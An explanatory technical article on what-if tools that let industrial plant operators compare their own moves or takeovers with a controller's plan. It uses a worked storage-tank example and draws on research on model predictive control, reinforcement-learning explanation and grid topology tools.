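# What-if tools for testing an operator's move against a plant controller's model

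## What operators ask and which model answers

A what-if tool for plant control is software that lets an operator try a change to an industrial process before making it on the plant. Refineries, chemical works and water systems run much of their equipment through automatic controllers, which set pumps, valves and the target values that smaller control loops follow. Some controllers plan ahead using a plant model, which is a set of equations or a learned simulator that predicts how the plant will respond. Others learned their behaviour in a simulator beforehand. An operator who doubts a controller's planned action can use a what-if tool to compare it with an alternative and, ideally, to find out why the controller chose it. The main difficulty is that the tool often uses the same model that guided the controller, so if that model is wrong, both the controller's plan and the operator's check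 of it are wrong.

### The operator's choice

Until the 1950s, process plants depended largely on the skill of the people who worked the controls. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) describes how automatic control then grew in scope and fell in price, plants cut labour, and operators who had once run a few loops by hand came to supervise many. Operators now oversee hundreds of process variables at once and must cope when the plant leaves its normal state, according to Control Global's trade-press report *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). A single controller can account for many of these variables. At the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada, the controller on the catalytic cracker (the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products) has 44 inputs and 64 outputs, according to *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model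 Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020).

The controller proposes moves, which are changes to a pump, valve, setpoint or limit. The operator can accept a move, change it, or take over. Changing it usually means adjusting the limits within which the controller may work. A takeover can be partial. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for air-separation plants in which the trainee can take over any of ten variables at any time while a model-based controller runs the rest. Taking over even one variable changes what the controller has to do with the others. In one trial, a novice controlled a single variable by hand. The corresponding flow failed to rise in step with two others, and the indicator the developers were watching began to fluctuate.

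Operators have reasons to want a different move from the controller's. These controllers make a plant more profitable by running it close to its limits, and Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* notes that they remove the "safety cushion" that some other control systems leave. Elnawawi explains that operators prefer to stay further from the economic optimum than the controller does. A plant swings more widely under human control, so it needs more room before a safety limit, and equipment at full capacity worries the people who have to keep it safe and working. An odd move can also come from a limit that somebody tightened while an instrument was faulty. The fault takes days or weeks to clear, nobody resets the limit, and the controller reaches its targets by other means, such as cutting the feed. In UBC's *L1a Visualization Example*, a set of teaching slides, this leads to a phone call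 in which the operator asks why the controller dropped the production rate, and the engineer doesn't know either.

That caller is asking "why?". An operator with an alternative already in mind is asking "what if?", and the two questions need different machinery.

### A constructed example

An invented storage tank, simpler than any real plant, illustrates the choice. The tank has an area of 500 m² and a level of 3.0 m, with a high limit of 4.0 m. The metered inflow and the pumped outflow are both 1,000 m³/h, so the level is steady. Electricity is about to become expensive for two hours. The controller's plan cuts pumping to 800 m³/h for those two hours and lets the tank fill, but the operator would rather keep pumping at 1,000 m³/h.

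The level rises each hour by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area. Under the controller's plan that is 200 / 500 = 0.4 m an hour, which takes the level to 3.8 m after two hours, 0.2 m below the limit. The tank then holds an extra 400 m³, which the pumps can clear once power is cheap. Under the operator's alternative the level stays at 3.0 m and the plant pays the higher rate for the full flow. Researchers who study explanation call such an alternative a foil, meaning an option to compare with what the controller did or proposes to do.

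Neither choice is foolish. The operator may have heard that a unit upstream will start early, which is in nobody's equations.

### How a controller arrives at 800

Model predictive control (MPC) is the established way to plan moves like this one. *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) defines it as a class of algorithms that use an explicit process model to compute a series of moves that optimise the plant's future behaviour. Shell engineers built the first practical version in the late 1970s, and it was standard in refineries by the mid-1980s, according to the technical blog post *MPC finally explained*.

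The controller works in a cycle. Suppose that for the tank it runs every 15 minutes. It reads the present level and predicts later ones with the equation

level(next) = level(now) + ¼ h × (inflow − outflow) / 500 m².

The controller then searches for the sequence of pumping rates that gives the lowest electricity bill while keeping every predicted level at or below 4.0 m. The search covers a fixed period ahead, called the horizon. Here the horizon has to extend past the two expensive hours, because a calculation that stopped there would count the stored 400 m³ as free. The controller applies only the first step of the best sequence, setting the pumps to 800. Fifteen minutes later, the level should be 3.10 m. The controller then repeats the whole calculation, starting from the actual gauge reading, which might be 3.12 m.

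This constant replanning keeps small errors from piling up, because each plan starts from the current instrument readings. It does not by itself correct the equation, so the next plan uses the same one.

Commercial controllers do the same thing on a larger scale, usually in two layers. A Honeywell patent document, *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), describes both. Perhaps once a minute, an optimiser calculates the most profitable state the plant could settle in, and a second calculation finds a smooth path there that breaks no limits. The path may contain 60 to 120 future moves for one variable, but the controller generally makes one of them and discards the rest.

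In reinforcement learning, the designers write down a reward, such as a score that falls with the electricity bill and falls steeply if the level passes 4.0 m. A program then tries moves, nearly always in a simulator, and adjusts a neural network until its choices earn a high total reward over the long run. The trained network is a policy, which takes in readings and outputs a move. Some reinforcement-learning controllers keep a model and plan with it, but many policies run without one. According to *MPC finally explained*, MPC solves an optimisation problem at every sample, while a policy needs only a single pass through its network, which takes microseconds, and any model it has is implicit in the network's weights.

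Given a level of 3.0 m and a high price, a trained policy might also output 800, but it would not contain the forecast of 3.8 m. An operator can view an MPC controller's forecast on a screen, whereas this kind of policy produces only the move, so any forecast has to come from a separate simulator.

### Forecasts and what-if queries

Showing an MPC controller's forecast takes little extra work, because the controller computes it anyway. In a thread on Emerson's user forum, *is it possible to display the control horizon in MPC operate Pro*, someone who wanted to watch a controller before turning it on found that one product plots the prediction and another also plots the planned moves. For the tank, such a screen would show a line climbing from 3.0 to 3.8 m and a pumping rate of 800. That is useful, but it doesn't show what would happen at a rate of 1,000.

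A what-if query is an operator's request to predict what would follow from making a stated alternative move now. It differs from a forecast display only in that the operator supplies the alternative.

Older work on predictor displays shows how little a forecast and a what-if tool can differ. Warner's *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, a report for NASA, studied a scheme by H. Ziebolz in which a model of the controlled system runs repeatedly, much faster than real time, and shows the operator the predicted response. The prediction rests on assumptions about future control inputs and disturbances. The display gives a forecast if the designer fixes those assumptions (for example, that the controls stay where they are), and answers what-if queries if the operator can change them. Goillau, writing in 1978, thought the evidence for these displays overwhelmingly favourable but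 found that most of it came from simulated vehicles and weapons, with few real applications. Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988), in *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid*, tried predictive graphics with the operators of MIT's research reactor and reported a benefit.

By then many operators were supervising controllers that moved several variables together. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed what these operators have to work out and then designed the MPC Elucidator, the best-known attempt to improve their screens. The analysis found that the existing screens, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, which use the redesign as a case study, reproduce one of the old pages. To check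 one refinery temperature, which reads 579.3 between limits of 400 and 600, the operator has to pick those three numbers out of some thirty fields of tuning weights, ramp rates and status flags. To see what affects that temperature, the operator turns to another page, a grid of 15 rows and 11 columns of numbers. The Elucidator shows much of this information graphically.

It probably also let operators try moves, though the evidence is indirect. Three of the paper's four authors, Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer, are the inventors named in a 2005 Honeywell patent, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same*, which covers small gauges showing a variable against its limits. The 2001 Honeywell document shows a screen with gauges of the same kind and a button marked "What If". The MIT slides, which cite the Elucidator paper, list "What-if" among the redesign's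 supports for interaction.

In the 2001 design, the operator drags a flag on the gauge to a new limit, within harder limits that engineers have set, and presses "What If". The controller runs one iteration with the new limit and plots the predictions. The operator can then press "Enter" to apply the change or "Restore" to bring back the old value. For example, an operator at the tank could raise the lower limit on pumping to 1,000 m³/h, press "What If" and see the predicted level flatten at 3.0 m. This might not work with a reinforcement-learning policy. If the limits were used only as penalties during training, the operator has no limit to change in the trained network unless its designers made one an input.

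Plants were slow to adopt these tools. Elnawawi's industrial partners told him that the Elucidator was less widely implemented than expected, and in 2020 he described commercial packages that still spread a controller's state across many static tabs.

### Four models that can answer

Honeywell's button sends the query to the controller's own model. This arrangement needs the fewest resources, and the answer accurately shows what the controller would do under the new limit. But it is weaker evidence about the plant, because it shares every error with the plan it is supposed to test. If the inflow figure is too low, the predicted level is too low for both the cut and the hold.

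A reinforcement-learning policy usually has no such model to consult, so the natural substitute is the simulator it trained in. A rollout, which simulates one future from a given starting state, will show how the policy behaves and what the simulator predicts for the operator's alternative. But the policy also learned from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated tank fills more slowly than the real one, training will have rewarded cuts in pumping that are too deep, and a rollout in the same simulator will make those cuts look safe. This shared error is as serious as it is with an MPC controller's own model, and it is harder to see because it is in the network's weights rather than in an equation an engineer could read.

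A process simulator that engineers built separately, from physics and equipment data, provides a more independent check. MathWorks, which sells software for designing MPC, documents how to run a controller against its own internal model and how to run a linear controller against a separate nonlinear model of the plant. Only the second arrangement can reveal conditions where the controller's linear approximation fails. Equinor's *MPC Integration for NeqSim Process Systems* describes a package that links the company's thermodynamic simulator directly to MPC. There are good engineering reasons to link them, but if the controller's model comes from the simulator, the simulator is no longer an independent check on that model.

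The remaining candidate is a simulator learned from plant records. It is less independent of the controller's model than it sounds. MPC models commonly come from process data too, as Elnawawi explains, and engineers rarely refit them because the tests disrupt production. Two models fitted to the same months of data from the same flow meter will both inherit the meter's bias. Records also lack examples of the moves operators are likely to ask about. If the controller has cut pumping in every high-price period for a year, the data hold no example of anyone pumping 1,000 m³/h through one, and the learned simulator has to extrapolate. That is harmless for the tank, whose physics is a single subtraction, but may not be for a distillation column, where dozens of variables interact.

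How much error a simulator shares with the controller therefore depends less on its type than on who built it, which data they used, and whether the controller's model came from the same source. All four usually start from the plant's present readings, so a level gauge that reads 3.0 m when the water stands at 3.3 m will start them all 0.3 m too low.

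## How to state the alternative move or takeover

Suppose an operator asks, "What if I keep pumping?" Before a simulator can compute the tank's level, someone has to specify five things: which variable changes, to what value, for how long, who controls the plant afterwards, and which disturbances to assume (outside influences that the controller doesn't set, such as the tank's inflow). A colleague could infer roughly what the operator meant, but the software has to supply a default for anything left out, and the operator may never find out what that default was.

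### What the missing details change

The statement of a move includes a variable and a value, such as an outflow of 1,000 m³/h. The choice of variable matters because setting a flow differs from setting a pump speed. A pump at a fixed speed delivers less when the pressure downstream rises.

How long the move lasts and what the controller does afterward matter more. Suppose the operator holds 1,000 m³/h for the first half hour of expensive power and then lets the controller resume. The level is still 3.0 m, and 90 minutes of expensive power remain. If the controller returns to its old rate of 800 m³/h, the tank ends at 3.6 m. If it instead aims for the 3.8 m it had planned, it cuts pumping to about 733 m³/h and stores the same 400 m³ as before, so the operator has done little except delay the filling by half an hour. Both are correct answers to "what if I keep pumping for half an hour?", and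 the operator needs to know which one the tool is showing.

The result also depends on the inflow assumed in the query. If it stays at 1,000 m³/h, holding the pumps steady just costs money. Suppose instead that the upstream unit starts early and raises the inflow to 1,300 m³/h after the first hour. The controller's plan, run unchanged, takes the level to 3.4 m after an hour and to the 4.0 m limit 36 minutes later. Under the operator's alternative, the level reaches only 3.6 m by the end of the second hour. A real MPC controller would replan, so running its plan unchanged is also a choice about who is in control. The operator asked because of the upstream unit, so a query that leaves the inflow at 1,000 m³/h tests the alternative against a future the operator doesn't expect.

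Questions about the past need the same care, because the answer depends on the conditions at the time. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies a mobile-network operator who gives written instructions to a large language model, which then configures a base station. Afterwards the operator asks what a different instruction would have led to. The method infers the conditions of the original episode and replays the new instruction under them in a simplified simulator. Over 100 test cases, the mean error in the predicted data rate was 0.15 for the replay and 0.28 for a fresh run on the more detailed emulator that stood in for the real network. The replay did better despite its cruder model because it kept the original conditions. A phone network isn't a process plant, but an operator who asks whether the tank would have stayed lower last night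 also needs last night's inflow, not a typical one.

### Forms of query

Holding a value is the simplest request. It takes one variable away from the controller for a stated time.

When the operator changes a limit or a target, the controller still chooses the moves but has to achieve something different. At the tank, an operator who worries about overflow could lower the high limit from 4.0 m to 3.4 m. The controller may then store up to 200 m³, perhaps by pumping at 900 for two hours, which saves some money and still leaves a margin. This query is often better when the operator cares about an outcome rather than a particular pumping rate, but it doesn't show what would happen when pumping at exactly 1,000.

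Engineers can turn a recurring objection into a permanent limit. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed switching arrangements to the operator of a high-voltage grid and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then coded the answers as constraints for the optimiser.

An operator may also want the controller to behave more gently or more boldly without having a number in mind. Or the operator may want to replace the controller's decision-making entirely with another rule, such as "run the pump flat out above 3.5 m and slowly below it". Under a rule, unlike a held value, the moves depend on what the simulated plant does. The largest request is a partial or complete takeover.

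Researchers also use "counterfactual" for a different question. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes methods that search for a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. For the tank, the question is how high the level would have to be for the controller to keep pumping at 1,000. The operator learns something about the controller this way, but doesn't test a move on the plant model. According to the same paper, researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

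### TalkToAgent and the four tanks

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that accepts several of these forms in plain English and runs them against a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The test plant is the four-tank process, a well-known benchmark in control research. Two upper tanks drain by gravity into two lower ones, and two pumps supply the water. The controller sets the two pump voltages, each between 0.1 and 10, to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. Each pump feeds more than one tank, so a change that helps one lower level disturbs the other. A level can also move away from its target before moving towards it.

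In the simulation, the targets jumped every 800 seconds, and the policy chose new voltages every 20 seconds. The policy's reward fell with the squared distance between each level and its target, and fell slightly with abrupt voltage changes. The example queries start at 4,000 seconds, when the targets change and the first lower tank's level starts moving in the wrong direction. An operator might want to step in then. Each alternative runs for 200 seconds, or ten moves, and then the policy resumes control.

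The researchers distinguish three kinds of counterfactual. The action-based kind holds an action at a chosen value. Their short example sets pump 1 to 2.5 V but doesn't specify a duration or a setting for pump 2. Another version sets pump 1 to 2.5 V and pump 2 to 7.5 V from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds. When the software ran this version, the first lower tank overshot its target, the second fell short, and the levels took longer to settle than under the policy.

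A behaviour-based counterfactual turns words such as "conservative" or "aggressive" into a number, α, and applies it to the policy's moves:

a_new(t) = a_new(t−1) + α(a_old(t) − a_new(t−1))

Here a_old(t) is the voltage the policy originally chose at step t, and a_new(t) is the voltage in the alternative run. With α = 1 the two are identical. With α = 0.3, the value in the researchers' example, each step moves the new voltage only 30% of the way from its previous value to the original policy's choice. If the original policy jumps from 4 V to 8 V and stays there, the new voltage goes to 5.2, 6.04 and then 6.63 V, reaching about 7.9 V at the tenth step. With α = 1.5, the same jump produces 10, 7, 8.5 and 7.75 V, so the voltage overshoots and gradually settles at 8 V. With α = 2 it would never settle. This is a rather specific meaning of "bolder", and an operator might have meant something else,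 such as reacting earlier.

Another limitation of the formula is that a_old comes from the original run, so the alternative is a smoothed copy of moves that suited the original levels. A cautious controller would respond to the levels its own moves had produced. The query therefore estimates the effect of making these particular moves gentler, which is narrower than the effect of using a gentler controller.

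For "opposite" behaviour, the researchers use a different formula that mirrors the moves around the starting voltage, because a negative α in the first formula could make the values grow without bound. They asked whether opposite moves would stop the first tank's initial swing in the wrong direction. The moves immediately reduced that swing but worsened the second tank's swing and overall control.

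A policy-based counterfactual substitutes another control rule. In the example, an on-off controller sets each pump to 8 V when the error in the lower tank of the same number is below zero, and to 1 V otherwise. The first level dropped sharply below its target and the second overshot. This poor result may be partly due to how the rule was written, rather than to on-off control itself. The researchers found that, at 4,020 seconds, the original policy set pump 1 mainly by the error in tank 2 and pump 2 mainly by the error in tank 1, whereas the on-off rule pairs each pump with the tank of the same number. The rule's sign also needs checking, because "error below zero" means the level is too high if the error is target minus level, but too low if it is level minus target.

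TalkToAgent turns an English sentence into a run using five copies of a language model (GPT-4.1 by default), each with different instructions. A coordinator chooses the kind of query and extracts the times and values. For a substitute rule, a coder writes a short program, an evaluator checks whether the resulting moves match the request, and a debugger suggests corrections if the program fails. An explainer describes the resulting plots. The coder accepts only simple rules and has instructions to refuse requests for MPC or for PID control, the standard feedback loop in industry. This is a serious gap for plant use, because an operator who distrusts a learned controller would naturally want to compare it with the ordinary loop it replaced.

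The researchers wrote 90 test queries, with 10 of the policy-based kind and 20 of each other kind. Forty of the 90 asked for explanations that need no alternative move. With a few labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 classified 97.5% of the queries correctly, averaged over ten repetitions. Its accuracy was 96.6% without examples, and the smallest model tested reached 85%. Most errors came from behaviour-based queries such as "keep the same action", which could reasonably belong to any of the three kinds. In a separate test of ten substitute rules, repeated seven times, the software had up to ten attempts at each program. The debugging step reduced the number of attempts and outright failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same mistake. The evaluator also caught programs that ran but did the wrong thing, including one that didn't follow the query's requirement to keep pump 1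 at maximum whenever a level was low.

These are good results for sorting and coding, but no operators took part, and the researchers wrote the queries themselves, knowing which kinds the software could handle. The test plant was also the benchmark simulator in which the policy had trained, so the model and the "plant" could not differ. The 97.5% therefore measures how well the software recognises a request, not whether the predicted levels would match those in real tanks.

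Two papers connect language models to larger simulators. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) describes an assistant that runs a commercial process simulator from written requests, so the user needn't work through menus or write scripts. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe a similar link to a grid simulator at RTE, the French transmission operator. A planning program breaks the request into steps, and the user approves the plan before it runs. The approval step would be a good point to show the completed query, including defaults. Their software also keeps the modified grid in memory between requests, so a second question can build on the first. They report successful preliminary runs but have yet to measure accuracy or conduct user studies.

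### Taking over and handing back

In TalkToAgent's examples, control passes from the policy at exactly 4,000 seconds and returns to it exactly 200 seconds later. A person can't take over with such exact timing, so a takeover query needs more detail.

In the tank example, one hour into the expensive period, the level is 3.4 m and the upstream unit has just raised the inflow to 1,300 m³/h. If the controller keeps pumping at 800 m³/h when it should respond, the level will rise by 1.0 m an hour. The operator wants to know whether a takeover would keep it below 4.0 m.

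The run has to start from the state at handover, which will differ from the present state. Suppose the operator needs ten minutes to notice the rise, check the gauge and decide, and the pumps need five more to speed up. If we assume the pumps deliver 800 until they reach the higher speed, the level will be 3.65 m by then. A query that starts the faster pumping at 3.4 m understates the level by a quarter of a metre and makes the takeover look safer than it is.

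How long the operator can wait then depends on the available controls. If the pumps can deliver 1,500 m³/h, the level falls as soon as they reach that rate. The operator has to begin the takeover before the level passes 3.75 m, which will happen in 21 minutes. This latest safe moment is very sensitive to the assumed delay. If the whole process takes 30 minutes instead of 15, only 6 minutes remain.

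Suppose one pump is out for maintenance and the others can deliver only 1,200. Even at full speed, the level keeps rising by 0.2 m an hour. If the high inflow lasts another two hours after the pumps reach full speed, the tank needs 0.4 m of room at that point, plus 0.25 m for the rise during the delay. The operator should therefore have begun the takeover at 3.35 m. It is now too late, and the operator needs another move, such as asking the upstream unit to hold back flow.

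If the takeover is partial, as in the air-separation training system, the query also has to list what stays automatic. For example, if the tank's controller also sets a valve on the inflow, it could open that valve and refill the tank that the operator is trying to empty. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which discusses power grids, railways and air traffic, argues that when people and software share control, both need to know who is doing what, when and how. It also calls for highly automated systems to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in fine detail. A simulated takeover should reproduce whichever division of work the real plant would allow.

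The end of the takeover needs conditions as well. "Hand back when the level is below 3.3 m and the inflow has been steady for 15 minutes" is safer to simulate than "hand back after an hour", because nobody knows where the level will be after an hour. The run should continue past the handback, because electricity may still be expensive and the controller may begin filling the tank again at once. If the controller resumes from its own last setting of 800 m³/h while the operator is pumping at 1,500 m³/h, the flow also drops by 700 m³/h in a single step. Control engineers avoid this with "bumpless transfer", in which the controller starts from the operator's value. The simulation has to use the same handback method as the plant.

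### The operator's own plan beside GridOptions

GridOptions is a planning tool at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. It recommends changes to the connections inside substations and leaves the decision to the operator, so an operator's alternative move would be compared with a recommendation rather than an automatic action. Opening a switch between two busbars (the metal bars that the lines connect to) sends power along other routes and can relieve an overloaded line without paying a power station to change its output.

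*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the tool's first version, which covered nine controllable substations. A strategy specifies the grid's arrangement for every time step of the next day. The software screens the possible arrangements with a fast approximate calculation, looks for strategies that balance line loading against the amount of switching, and picks about 20 to 30 of them for a fuller calculation. In the first deployment, however, operators saw a fixed shortlist, which engineers would update perhaps once a month, because a new set every day would have taken too long to compute and operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. Often a fairly simple strategy reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

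Operators can sort these strategies, compare them hour by hour and inspect the switches involved, but they can't enter one of their own. Viebahn and colleagues list interactive calculations for "more flexible action exploration" among possible extensions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose, more specifically, that operators insert remedial actions they have devised themselves and compare them with the recommended ones. They expect this to help operators learn and stay motivated. The idea remains a proposal. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis carried out with TenneT, still describes GridOptions as giving advice in one direction only.

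Without such a feature, operators have to test their own ideas somewhere else. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a grid dispatcher might respond to an AI assistant's recommendation by accepting it, asking for more information, or looking for a different action with an exploration program or by manual simulation. Manual simulation makes a fair comparison harder, because the operator has to make sure that both plans use the same grid data and forecast. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) develop a planning method for TenneT's grid and state that they treat the forecast of generation and demand as fixed, although it is uncertain. If an operator expects less wind than the forecast, both plans need to be recalculated with the lower figure.

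A prototype from RWTH Aachen University, described in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the proposal. It lets the user confirm, edit, add or forbid a switching action and then run the optimiser again. For each hour, the user also sets whether the optimiser must leave the arrangement fixed, may choose from a list the user has narrowed, or may choose from everything available. The user therefore decides before the run whether the software may undo their move.

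They tried it on 12 hours of a test grid modelled on Germany's expected network in 2037. The optimiser's first plan needed 76 switching actions, partly because it kept alternating between two arrangements that were almost equally good. The researchers fixed one of them for the later hours and edited another arrangement by hand, which reduced the total to 10 and worsened the optimiser's score by only 0.2%. The final plan included an arrangement that was not among the optimiser's original options. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows how a person's alternative can be worth entering even when it slightly worsens the optimiser's score.

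### A checklist for the query

The table gives each detail for the tank. The last four rows apply only to a takeover and use the example in which the level has reached 3.4 m.

| Detail to state | Tank example |
|---|---|
| Variable | Outflow, as a flow and not as a pump speed |
| Value or rule | 1,000 m³/h |
| Start and duration | Now, for two hours |
| Other variables | The controller keeps them |
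| Control afterwards | The controller resumes and may replan freely |
| Disturbances | Inflow of 1,000 m³/h for one hour, then 1,300 |
| Foil | The controller's own plan, with replanning, under the same inflow |
| Horizon | Six hours, to include pumping out the stored water |
| Delay before the takeover has effect | 15 minutes, and again with 30 |
| Controls available | Pumps up to 1,500 m³/h |
| Latest safe moment | For the tool to calculate: 21 minutes from now, or 6 with the longer delay |
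| Conditions for handing back | Level below 3.3 m and inflow steady for 15 minutes |

The easiest mistake is to leave unstated whether the controller will undo the operator's move. After the half-hour hold at the tank, the controller resumed and stored the same 400 m³, so the hold did not keep the level down as it had appeared it would. Another mistake is to let the controller replan in one run but freeze its plan in the other, because the comparison then partly measures the effect of replanning. Both runs should also assume the same disturbances, so if the operator expects more inflow, both should include the extra water.

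Operators can also stop the run too soon or look only at the period they changed. In the Aachen case, costs fell sharply in the seventh hour, although nobody had changed that hour's arrangement, because power stations can adjust their output only gradually and changes in neighbouring hours carried over. When a request contains a word like "gentler", the operator should ask to see the number and the moves the software has substituted for it.

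## How to simulate the alternative from the plant's present state

Once the query is complete, the tool runs two simulations from the same starting point, one with the controller's plan and one with the foil. Both have to start from the plant's present state, which nobody knows exactly, while a training simulator can start from any condition the instructor chooses. Galan, De Prada and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation*, give the need to start from the present state as part of the reason few plants have adopted simulation for operating decisions, though engineers have long proposed it. Simulators often run offline, with static models and no link to the plant's other software, but control room staff need a prediction based on the current state and the decision they are considering.

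### Estimating the present state

The tank has only one state, its level, and a gauge measures it. Most plants also have quantities that no instrument measures. In a distillation column, for example, sampling the gas at every stage is inconvenient. A model can estimate these quantities, as *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) explains. The model runs alongside the plant with the same valve and pump settings, and software adjusts the model's inputs and parameters until its outputs match the plant's readings. Operators can then read the unmeasured quantities from the model. When the model is a full dynamic simulator, engineers call this tracking simulation.

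A Kalman filter is a standard way to make the adjustment. At each step it predicts the next reading and then moves part of the way towards the actual one:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

If the model predicts a level of 3.10 m, the gauge reads 3.12 m and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 3.105 m. The filter calculates K from how noisy the gauge is and how uncertain the model is. A noisy gauge gives a small K, so the estimate stays near the prediction.

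Galan and colleagues use a method that looks further back, called moving horizon estimation. The software collects the measurements and moves from a recent period, say the past hour. It guesses the plant's state at the start of that hour, along with any uncertain parameters and unmeasured disturbances, and simulates forward to the present. An optimiser then revises the guess to make the following sum, in which engineers weight each term, as small as possible:

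(starting state − its previous estimate)² + (changes in the disturbances)² + (measurements − model outputs)²

The first two terms stop the software from explaining every small fluctuation in an instrument's readings with a new starting state or a sudden disturbance. The final state of the best-fitting simulation is the estimate of the plant's present state, and the what-if runs start from it.

Suppose both of the tank's flow meters read 1,000 m³/h, but the gauge reading has risen from 2.94 to 3.00 m over the past hour. A rise of 0.06 m over 500 m² is 30 m³, so the software might infer an unmetered inflow of 30 m³/h. If that inflow continues, the level will be 3.12 m at the end of the operator's two-hour hold, instead of 3.00 m. But the readings would be the same if the level were steady and the gauge were drifting. The weights largely determine which explanation the software produces, so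 the operator should be able to see the inferred inflow before relying on the runs.

The method has to handle a much larger system at the Petronor refinery in northern Spain, where Galan and colleagues studied a hydrogen network that links 18 plants. The refinery already collects 171 flow and 18 purity measurements and uses two-hour averages to find a set of values that satisfies the network's mass balances. This averaging smooths out the changes an operator might be asking about, so the researchers take many slow-moving parameters from the averages and estimate the current state separately. They report estimation errors in line with industrial standards for online measurements.

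They then simulated two possible responses in each of two cases. When demand for hydrogen changed, a response within a single plant could give a worse result than one across the whole network, and an operator watching that plant might easily miss this. The simulator's equations match those of the refinery's economic optimiser, so values can pass directly between them. This also means the simulator is not an independent check on the optimiser's proposals.

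### Copying the plant and the controller

The what-if tool loads the estimated state into the sandbox, a copy of the plant model on which operators can try moves without affecting the plant. It must also load the controller's internal memory. An ordinary feedback loop, for instance, stores a running total of past errors, and an MPC controller may store its last move and a correction for recent prediction errors. Some learned policies also keep information from earlier readings.

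Suppose the tank's controller has detected that the level rises by 0.12 m every 15 minutes, while its equation predicts 0.10 m. The difference corresponds to 40 m³/h of extra inflow. A controller that has stored this estimate will pump at 840 m³/h to reach 3.8 m after two hours. A fresh copy without the stored estimate starts at 800 m³/h, so the operator would be comparing their alternative with a plan that the real controller won't follow.

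Both runs then use the disturbance forecast stated in the query. If that forecast is uncertain, the tool can repeat both runs under several forecasts, such as a steady inflow of 1,000 m³/h and a rise to 1,300 m³/h. If the simulator adds random variation, both runs should use the same random values. Otherwise, some of the difference between their results will be due to chance.

The sandbox should also have read-only access to the plant's data, with no permission to write a setpoint or a valve position, so that a wrong script or button press can't change the plant. An operator who likes the result should have to enter the move separately through the plant's normal controls. The plant's state will have changed by then, so an operator who has deliberated for long should rerun the simulation first.

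### Fixed moves or moves that react

An open-loop rollout applies a sequence of moves chosen beforehand, regardless of how the simulated plant responds. In a closed-loop rollout, the controller or a simulated operator chooses each move based on the simulated readings. Both are valid, depending on whether the user wants to know the effect of fixed moves or of moves that adapt to the plant's response.

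An open-loop run can make a controller look worse than it is by predicting an overflow that the controller would prevent. In the earlier example, where the inflow rises to 1,300 m³/h when the level is 3.4 m, the tank reaches its limit in 36 minutes if pumping stays at 800 m³/h. But even if the real controller takes a full 15-minute cycle to respond, the level is only 3.65 m when it raises pumping to 1,200 m³/h, and 3.8 m after the remaining 45 minutes of the hour.

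A closed-loop run can make a bad move look harmless, because the simulated controller corrects its effects. Suppose an operator tries pumping at only 600 m³/h for an hour. The level climbs to 3.8 m, then the simulated controller takes over and pumps harder, and the level never crosses the limit. But if the controller fails to resume and the pumps stay at 600 m³/h, the level reaches 4.0 m after another 15 minutes. The closed-loop graph doesn't show how much the result depends on the controller resuming, so it is also worth comparing the pump flows in the two runs. A controller can hold the levels close together by pumping much harder in one of them.

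During a takeover, the operator reacts to changes in the plant in place of the controller. A simulation that holds the pumps at 1,000 m³/h while inflow rises to 1,300 m³/h underestimates an operator who would notice the rise and pump faster. The simulation can instead represent the operator with a written rule, such as "pump at 1,500 m³/h once the level passes 3.5 m", and include the takeover delay.

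### The tank over two hours and over six

With a correct model and a steady inflow, the level after two hours is 3.8 m under the controller's plan and 3.0 m under the operator's hold. The operator could also hold for one hour and then hand back control. An open-loop run of this option returns to the original schedule, pumps at 800 m³/h in the second hour, and ends at 3.4 m. In a closed-loop run, the controller still has a target of storing 400 m³ in the tank before power gets cheaper, so it cuts pumping to 600 m³/h and the level ends at 3.8 m.

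To compare costs, suppose that pumping a cubic metre costs 6 cents while power is expensive and 2 cents afterwards. In every run in the table, the pumps remove the stored volume during the four cheap hours, so the level is back at 3.0 m after six hours.

| Run | Pumping in hours 1 and 2 (m³/h) | Level after 2 hours | Cost over 2 hours | Cost over 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's plan | 800, then 800 | 3.8 m | €96 | €184 |
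| Operator's hold | 1,000, then 1,000 | 3.0 m | €120 | €200 |
| One-hour hold, original schedule | 1,000, then 800 | 3.4 m | €108 | €192 |
| One-hour hold, controller replans | 1,000, then 600 | 3.8 m | €96 | €184 |

After two hours the controller's plan appears to save €24, but pumping out the stored 400 m³ costs another €8, so the real saving is €16. Stopping at two hours can also make the plan look worse than it is, because the tank is then at its fullest and the return to 3.0 m is left out. If the simulation can't run for six hours, the tool can add the €8 to the plan's two-hour cost.

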